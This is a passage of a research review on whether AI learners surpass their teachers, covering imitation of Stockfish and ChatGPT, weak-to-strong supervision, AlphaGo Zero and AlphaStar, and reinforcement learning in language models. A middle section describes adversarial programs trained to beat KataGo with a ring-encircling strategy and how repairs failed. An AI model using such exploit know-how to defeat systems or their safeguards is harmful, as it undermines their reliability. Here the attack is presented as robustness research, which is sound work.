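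In the experiment on voting, each teacher knew a fixed share of the facts and gave random wrong answers of the right type for the rest, such as one country in place of another. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was trained to imitate 100 teachers who each knew only 20% of the facts, and it answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. The 80 or so teachers who were wrong about a given fact gave many different answers, so the correct one still got the most votes. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to its teachers' 20%.

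A second experiment tested specialisation, with teachers who knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. A parameter α controlled how closely they kept to these areas. If a teacher's accuracy in an area is s, the teacher writes down each belief about it with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, teachers never write about an area where they know nothing, while at α = 0.8 they still write down a fifth of their false beliefs about it. With enough teachers and a high α, the model came close to perfect accuracy, even when each teacher knew only 1% of the facts. It did worse as α fell.

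The hardest test used two-step questions in which each step was known to a different teacher. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-step examples from teachers who knew both steps. It learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the new two-step questions. Simple shortcuts, such as always naming the most common birthplace, would score 20%. Accuracy rose steadily as two-step examples were added, up to all 80,000 available. Rewording the single facts raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-step examples had no effect.

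When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose to over 60%. It therefore had the knowledge it needed, and much of its difficulty lay in combining two facts without writing the first one down. Abreu and colleagues count answers that rely on the written step as skill selection, so the clear evidence of the model surpassing every teacher is its 34% accuracy without that step, which is a modest success. None of their experiments tests skill discovery.

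### One strong teacher

The students in these experiments had many fallible teachers, whose errors could cancel out, but a student has much less room to improve on a single teacher that rarely errs. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to imitate the chess program Stockfish. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of the program about 24 years. The largest student had 270 million parameters. It predicted Stockfish's estimate for each legal move and played the move with the highest prediction, without looking further ahead.

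In a tournament among programs, the student earned a rating of 2299 and its teacher 2711. With that gap, the student should score about one point in every twelve games against its teacher. Larger students played better, but with diminishing returns. A student with 9 million parameters was rated 2025, one with 136 million was rated 2259, and doubling the size again added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether still larger networks would close the gap, and they consider this kind of training unlikely to produce a student that significantly outperforms its teacher.

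Part of the gap presumably exists because Stockfish searches through continuations and the student does not. But the lack of search cannot explain all of it, because in the same tournament a network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned through self-play, reached 2418 without search. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a later Leela network plays at grandmaster level without search and won all five games against a human rated above 2100.

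Ruoss and colleagues also tried a stricter form of imitation, in which small students learned only which move Stockfish preferred. These students solved 66% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 83% for students that learned the estimates. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, because a position with 30 legal moves supplies 30 estimates but only one best move.

The largest student reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level in fast games, but only 2299 against other programs there. The researchers suggest that people resign lost games that programs would play on, and that programs punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Part of the rating against people is also due to the teacher, Stockfish, which helped choose among the winning moves in clearly won positions. This gap of almost 600 points is a reason to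 be cautious about ChessFormer's rating too, since it comes entirely from games against a program.

*From Imitation to Interaction* (2026), a smaller study of the Austrian card game Schnapsen, reports a similar result. A network trained on recorded games of a search program could not outperform programs of that kind. Letting the teacher search more deeply when it produced the examples barely helped the student, so the teacher's extra skill evidently did not pass to the student through a fixed record of moves. A network trained by reinforcement learning beat strong versions of the search program, though not in every setting.

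### Copying the form of an answer

Language models learn the style of good answers much more easily than the knowledge behind them. In early 2023, several groups trained freely available models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported that the resulting models were almost as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on about 87,000 ChatGPT dialogues and answers, most of which users had shared online.

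The results at first impressed the researchers. About 70 crowd workers compared answers without knowing which system had written them, and judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The copy also closely matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy did too 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model and 83% for ChatGPT when asked again. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the copies were no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes worse.

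Gudibande and colleagues also made a narrower set of 6,000 questions and answers by asking ChatGPT for examples in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The scores on that test were as follows.

| Training on ChatGPT's outputs | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of dialogues | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow set of factual questions | 22 | 27 |

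ChatGPT scored 31, which was 11 points above the larger model before imitation training. Training on the narrow set raised the larger model's score by 7 points, while training on a much larger amount of general conversation lowered it by 5. Some of that loss may only reflect a chatty style on a test that requires short answers. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training on text, and that a thousandth as much imitation data cannot make up for a weaker starting model. Because the model did not reach its teacher's level, the results don't show whether a better student could surpass the teacher. They are relevant to data dependence, since scores improved only when the examples closely matched the test.

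These models were weak by later standards, and they mostly copied finished answers. Developers have since trained small models on the written reasoning of stronger ones, with much better results. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, and outperformed GPT-4 on mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4 was not its teacher, so this result does not show a student surpassing its teacher. According to *NaturalThoughts* (2025), such training can also give a student new elements of reasoning, which it can then use in reinforcement learning.

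The older problem has not quite gone away. The same work on Marco-o1 found that small students copied the pattern of long reasoning without its logic, repeating and doubting themselves until they ran out of room for an answer. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) also notes that students can pick up their teachers' needlessly long reasoning. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares 14 models with people on six kinds of reasoning task. Models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning wrote more on the problems that took people longer, and their imitators largely lost this pattern. This is evidence that the students reason differently from their teachers, but matching how long people think is not a measure of skill.

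A stronger model can be a worse teacher. In *SOD* (2026), student models wrote their own attempts at problems and learned from a teacher model's judgement of each step. A student with 0.6 billion parameters was noticeably less accurate when its teacher had 14 billion parameters than when it had 4 billion. Giving less weight to unreliable steps reversed this, so the student could still learn from the larger teacher.

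### A weak teacher for a strong student

OpenAI researchers turned the usual arrangement round because they expected people to have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on a task with correct answers. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on these labels. As a ceiling, they trained the same large model on correct answers. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

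(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised this to almost 80%. In chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, while those with teachers nearer their own level could recover more than 40%. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size improved the chess results. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

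Burns and colleagues suggest that the large student model had already learned most of what it needed from ordinary text, so the teacher's labels mainly indicated which of its abilities to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) includes this idea in a mathematical model by assuming that the student already knows the features relevant to the task. Many of the people who wrote the text could do the tasks well, so the student surpassed the teacher that labelled its examples but not necessarily everyone it had learned from. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and warn that abilities beyond the human level might be harder to draw out because no text displays them.

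The student's advantage also depends on imitating imperfectly. With unlimited labels and perfect imitation, it would reproduce every mistake and its recovered share would be zero. When trained on people's preferences, students far larger than their teachers often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the labels. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the recovered share, and about 15 on the language questions, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

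Later work supports this view. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error from the teacher's quality and warns against training for too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student with no more capacity than its teacher can still do better, and emphasises an intermediate number of labels. It cites experiments on language models in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated the gain, even for a much larger student. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead discards labels that are probably wrong, using a separate predictor that estimates from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is correct. Each student then teaches the next, and the gains accumulate. This method goes beyond strict imitation because the predictor adds a measure of the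 examples' quality.

A weak teacher can help a model even during pretraining on ordinary text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to match both real text and a teacher's predictions. A teacher less than half the student's size, trained on three-fifths as much text, raised the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.3% relative to training without a teacher. A teacher of the student's own size, trained on six times as much text, raised it by 4.3%, and one almost five times larger, trained on the same amount of text, raised it by only 2.8%. But the student would have outperformed the small teacher anyway, and most of the training signal in that case came from real text. Lu and Liu also found that imitating the teacher alone generally worked worse than the mixture, so their gains are not evidence that a model can surpass its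 teacher through imitation alone.

### What closed settings leave open

Closed settings make it possible to establish transcendence. Zhang and colleagues know the rating of ChessFormer's best teacher, and Abreu and colleagues know exactly which facts each of their teachers believed. Nobody could draw up such a list for a commercial language model, whose teachers include most of the people who have written on the internet. Two successful models are enough to refute the claim that no learner can surpass its teachers. But the experimenters chose the necessary conditions, so the results don't establish how often those conditions occur in ordinary text. In the voting experiment, for example, the simulated teachers made their errors independently, whereas people pick up misconceptions from one another.

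A fixed list of facts also cannot contain a discovery, because every correct answer is either on the list or follows from two of its entries. Chess leaves more room for discovery, so one could search ChessFormer's games for strong moves that its teachers never chose in comparable positions, and use Stockfish to confirm that they are good. A higher rating alone would not show that the model had found such moves, because it could also come from making fewer blunders.

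The small size of the models also limits what the negative results show. A network with 270 million parameters failed to match Stockfish, and one with a billion combined two facts only a third of the time. Larger models might do better, though preliminary trials by Abreu and colleagues suggested that size alone would help little with two-step questions. Most of the student models also learned only from their teachers' examples and judgements, and could not try a move of their own to find out whether it won.

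## Game-playing systems that learned with and without human examples

A program that learns by playing can learn from the results of its games as well as from human examples. Go offers the clearest available comparison of the two, because DeepMind trained networks of the same design on human games and on self-play. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

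### From human games to none

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's *policy network*, which assigns a probability to each possible move, to predict the moves of human experts, and then improved it by reinforcement learning. A *value network* learned to predict the winner from a given position, using games that the policy network played against itself. AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. These results show that a system can start by copying people and go on to beat the best of them, though they do not refute the teacher ceiling, which concerns imitation alone.

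AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started from random play and learned only from games against itself. For any position, a single network gives both a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).

### How search improves on the network

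To choose a move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every position s along the way, the simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, and Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. P(s,a) is the probability the network assigns to the move, and the constant c controls how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position the search has not examined, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

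Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3. After 100 simulations, 80 have tried A, with an average value of 0.1, and 20 have tried B, with an average of 0.3. With c = 1, A scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 10/81, or about 0.19, and B scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 10/21, or about 0.44. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B keeps looking better, it might receive 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, which would give it a search probability of 0.75.

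The search usually finds better moves than the network alone because it checks the consequences. The network may initially miss that move A loses a group five moves later, but once a simulation reaches that position, the network only has to recognise that the group is lost.

Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) ln p(a)

together with a small term that discourages large parameters. Here v is the network's value for the position, z is the actual result of the game (1 or −1), p(a) is the network's probability for each move and π(a) is the search's. In the example, the second term is 0.99 at first and falls to 0.56 if the network learns to match the search exactly. The improved network then guides a new search, which produces better games to learn from.

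The second term is the penalty used in imitation learning, with the search as the teacher. A network that imitated the search perfectly would only equal it, but searching with the improved network produces a stronger teacher for the next round, so the limit rises each round. The network never caught up with the search. Its final version had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with search. The first term is needed because it uses the results of finished games to correct the values that the search relies on.

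### Predicting experts and beating them

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. They tested both networks on professional games that neither had learned from.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won | 0.207 | 0.177 |

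The error is a mean squared error on a scale where rating every game as even would score 0.25. The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-play network was better at predicting who would win. (A sentence in the paper reverses the second result, but its table gives these figures.) The human-trained player was also stronger at the start, but the self-play player overtook and defeated it within 24 hours of training. Copying good players accurately and playing well are different skills, and at this level training a network to copy did not produce the strongest player.

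The human-trained network learned only from amateurs, though, and had no reinforcement learning afterwards. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and had some hand-designed knowledge of Go. It beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. This shows that human examples were unnecessary for reaching that level, but not that they did any harm, because the two programs also differed in other ways.

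The first AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that were previously unknown. Voting among teachers cannot explain these new variations, because no human teacher had supplied them. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

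### The same method in chess and shogi

AlphaZero generalised the method to other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves. The program overtook the shogi program Elmo after less than two hours of training; the chess program Stockfish after four hours; and, after eight hours, the Go program that had beaten Lee Sedol.

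In matches of 100 games, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo at shogi with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing more effectively which positions to examine. The short training times are a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised processors were generating the training games. The results still show that the method worked for games other than Go. Stockfish and Elmo relied on knowledge that people had built in over decades.

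### Why StarCraft still needed people

In the computer game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and neither can see everything the other is doing. At each step a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone gave it an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players but close to the 3,500 minimum for the players it had imitated. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, it was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It was still not superhuman, since some of the roughly 90,000 ranked players were better.

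The main reason for keeping human games was to help the agent explore. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground troops will use aircraft badly when it first tries them and lose more often, so training pushes it back towards ground troops. Aircraft improve its results only after thousands of well-chosen actions, which an agent acting at random is very unlikely to find.

AlphaStar therefore used the human games in three ways. Training started from the imitator, penalised the agent for departing too far from human play, and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues measured what each contributed in shorter runs on one map. On their rating scale, a player that does nothing scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418.

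| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, reinforcement learning produced a player weaker than the "very easy" opponent. Starting reinforcement learning from the imitator added only 84 points to the imitator's score, while the penalty added another 380. The human games thus seem to have helped most by keeping a range of strategies in use throughout training. A much longer run without them might have done better, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to catch up soon.

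AlphaStar also trained against a league of current and past agents rather than relying on simple self-play, which can cycle through the same strategies when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some agents in the league, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

### What the board games supplied

Three things made it possible to surpass human players without human examples. First, the rules were exact, so AlphaGo Zero's search could calculate the legal moves and the position each would lead to without error. Second, the program could play millions of games, limited only by computing power, against an opponent that was always at its own level. Third, every game ended with an unambiguous score. The scoring rules that people use for Go are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so DeepMind used a stricter set of rules for training.

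StarCraft shows that repeated play and a clear score are not always enough for a program to learn as AlphaGo Zero did. A program can play StarCraft many times, and the winner is always clear, but AlphaStar had no exact model of the game to search ahead with and could not see all of its opponent's units. Most work outside games is even harder to repeat and to score. A company cannot run the same year a million times to compare business plans, and if a plan fails, people may disagree about why. Writing software that has to pass automatic tests is closer to Go. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore good evidence about tasks that are easy to repeat and can be checked reliably, but much weaker evidence about other tasks.

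### How quickly programs crossed the human range

Programs took decades to get from beginner to superhuman level in chess and Go, and progress in other games was similarly slow. English draughts took more than 30 years, according to AI Impacts (2020). For StarCraft, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates about 21 years from beginner to high professional level, not including any further time needed to surpass the best players.

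AlphaZero crossed the whole human range of chess skill within four hours of training, whereas earlier chess programs took decades. The decades include the time researchers needed to invent better methods and manufacturers needed to build faster computers, while the four hours cover one training run after that work was done. The hours are the better guide when an existing method fits a new task, as with shogi, and the decades are more relevant when a task needs a method not yet invented.

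Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's learning progressed smoothly throughout training, and nothing in its method distinguished human-level play from any other level. This supports one part of the case for a smooth passage through human level.

### One network for each game

AlphaZero illustrates Forethought's distinction between a network and the algorithm that trained it. The same algorithm worked for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game from random parameters. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

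However, this is a weak test of transfer. Each network's input and output formats are specific to its game, so a Go network has no output for promoting a pawn. Nobody designed the networks to share knowledge, and the results don't show whether a system built differently could. The lack of transfer matters most in fields where, unlike in board games, a system can't practice millions of times.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

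KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly through self-play and is far stronger than any person in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

An adversarial program played against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

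The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took about 0.1% as much computation as training KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary, using 14% of KataGo's training computation, which found a more serious weakness. It places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround them with a ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before it loses the whole ring, often until the move before. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million simulations a move, which would take over an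 hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs. Its strategy is simple enough for a person to learn from the game records. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

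In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it could beat the repaired program again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two alternatives. For the first alternative, they ran nine rounds in which a program learned to resist the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat it again. For the second, they used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, instead of KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. They tested each repaired program against an adversary trained to attack it.

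| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks more difficult, but none of them removed the weakness. The adversary that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when that network searched 16 times as much, according to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research. A new adversary trained against the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The May 2024 version, the most recent that Tseng and colleagues tested, still lost more than half its games. They also found a different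 attack that beat the December 2023 version 91% of the time at 512 simulations by inducing it to give away two stones for no reason.

Human players find the new versions of the ring attack barely different from the old one and no harder to stop, but programs that practiced against one version gained only limited protection against the next. This is weak transfer within a single game. The vision transformer lost too, so the type of network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face a strategy that would fail against most people, and so may never learn to counter it. DeepMind used exploiters in AlphaStar's training to prevent such gaps, but did not directly test how well AlphaStar would play against opponents who studied its weaknesses.

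Some people in the forum discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* concluded that programs had not surpassed people at Go. One commenter objected that people had needed a large training run to find the strategy for them. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the years that players had been using KataGo. But a person who has been taught the strategy can use it without a computer. KataGo was superior to its opponents as long as they played ordinary good Go.

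## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities to language models

AlphaGo Zero learned new corner sequences through reinforcement learning, not from human games. Reinforcement learning also clearly raises language models' scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives the models new abilities or only makes them use more reliably what they had already learned from human text. If the second view is right, these models would share many of the limits of a system that only imitates people.

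### From a check to a change in the model

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method widely known when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It also trained a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training the model on worked solutions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training but were hard to read and mixed languages.

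GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares the reward for each, 1 or 0, with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. Suppose two of eight attempts at 17 × 24 reach the correct answer, 408. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each correct attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

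If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, every A is 0, and the problem contributes nothing to training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate how often a group contains the mix of right and wrong answers that the method needs. If the model solves a problem with probability p and writes G independent answers, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ. With eight answers, that chance is 99% when p is 50%, 15% when p is 2%, and 0.08% when p is 0.01%.

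So the model learns least from the problems furthest beyond its ability. Training on other problems can still make these solvable, because it changes the same parameters. The experiments mainly measure how often this happens.

### Counting the problems a model can solve

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy figure, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate for each problem

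pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With ten answers, two of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of these miss both correct answers. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Training can improve a model's score at one value of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, and lower it at another. For example, a base model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on a test would score 2% at k = 1 and about 98% at k = 200, since 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98. If training gave it a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest, it would score 54% at k = 1 but never more than 60%, and the base model would overtake it at k = 46. The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer,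 but someone with a reliable checker and a lot of computing power might prefer the base model.

Sampling many answers and checking them plays roughly the same role for a language model as search did for AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero's search grew stronger with each round of training. If a language model's pass@1 (the share of problems it solves in one attempt) rises while its pass@256 (the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts) stays the same, the model is only approaching a fixed limit.

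### The case that training adds nothing new

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. For mathematics, they mainly used the open Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The six mathematics tests ranged from school arithmetic to AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. They also tested two models on programming and one on mathematical problems with pictures.

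The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew, usually when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two trained models with especially good AIME results also lost their lead, though they had started up to 30 points ahead.

Yue and colleagues then compared which problems the models could solve. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model didn't solve. For two AIME problems, they also calculated the base model's probability of producing the trained model's solutions, and found that these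 were among the kinds of solution the base model already tends to write.

To see whether the choice of algorithm mattered, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with each of six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested the resulting models on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

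| | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| Six algorithms, lowest to highest | 23.8–28.1 | 67.0–69.7 | 73.5–75.6 | 96.4–97.4 |
| GRPO after three times as many steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These figures don't establish that the base model always scores higher at large k. All six algorithms scored slightly above it on MATH500 at k = 256, and three did on Omni-MATH, though differences this small may be noise. The downside of longer training is clearer. Tripling the number of steps raised the Omni-MATH score by about 3 points at k = 1 but lowered it by more than 4 at k = 256.

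The trained model may have lost some of its range because its answers became too alike. Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its answers varied as much as the base model's, which helped a little but did not close the gap. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 also helped but did not change the outcome.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar result in a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that the model got right only after training. Before training, the model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%.

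Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions scored above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation from a stronger model can teach new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do. But DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so what looks new in the distilled model may include abilities that DeepSeek-R1 gained through that training.

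Their explanation for the difference from Go is plausible, at least for short training runs. There are far too many possible texts for a model to find good solutions by writing at random, so it needs the habits it learned from human text. Those habits also make it less likely to try unfamiliar solutions, and most departures from the habits produce nonsense and earn no reward. AlphaStar's developers faced a similar exploration problem and used human games to deal with it.

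### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A correct final answer is weak evidence that a model can solve a problem if the model gets a thousand tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Language models can do better than random guessing without solving the problem, for example by making two errors that cancel out.

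Wen and colleagues therefore counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its version after reinforcement learning, and had a smaller language model judge each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the stricter count, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

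They also argue that a reward based only on the final answer should still improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time, and half of a model's solutions are sound. The average reward is 0.55, so sound solutions earn more than average and training favours them. The argument applies only to problems in the training set, and it fails where a model has a bad habit that produces right answers.

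The improvement did not appear on every benchmark. On MATH500 and an easier competition test, the base model could already reason correctly within a few attempts. The trained model showed no gain on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues suspect that training on problems with whole-number answers prepared it poorly for Minerva's physics problems.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read their base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. On AIME, they found one for five out of six problems, leaving aside one unclear case. They also removed the AIME problems whose answers a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the curves looked much the same on the remaining 18.

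These results are hard to reconcile fully. The hand checks on AIME covered only a few problems and used a 7-billion-parameter model, while Wen and colleagues used a language model as judge and checked only some of its judgments by hand. Still, the objection means that a crossing of ordinary pass@k curves on AIME is weak evidence unless someone also checks the reasoning. The objection applies less to programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck, and Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross there too.

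### New solutions hidden by lost ones

The share of problems a model solves within 256 attempts (pass@256) can fall even while it learns to solve new ones, if it loses others faster. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training makes such losses likely. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it in 256, since the chance of 256 failures is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. More practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can concentrate the model on the kinds of solution it already uses most, at the expense of rarer ones that other problems require.

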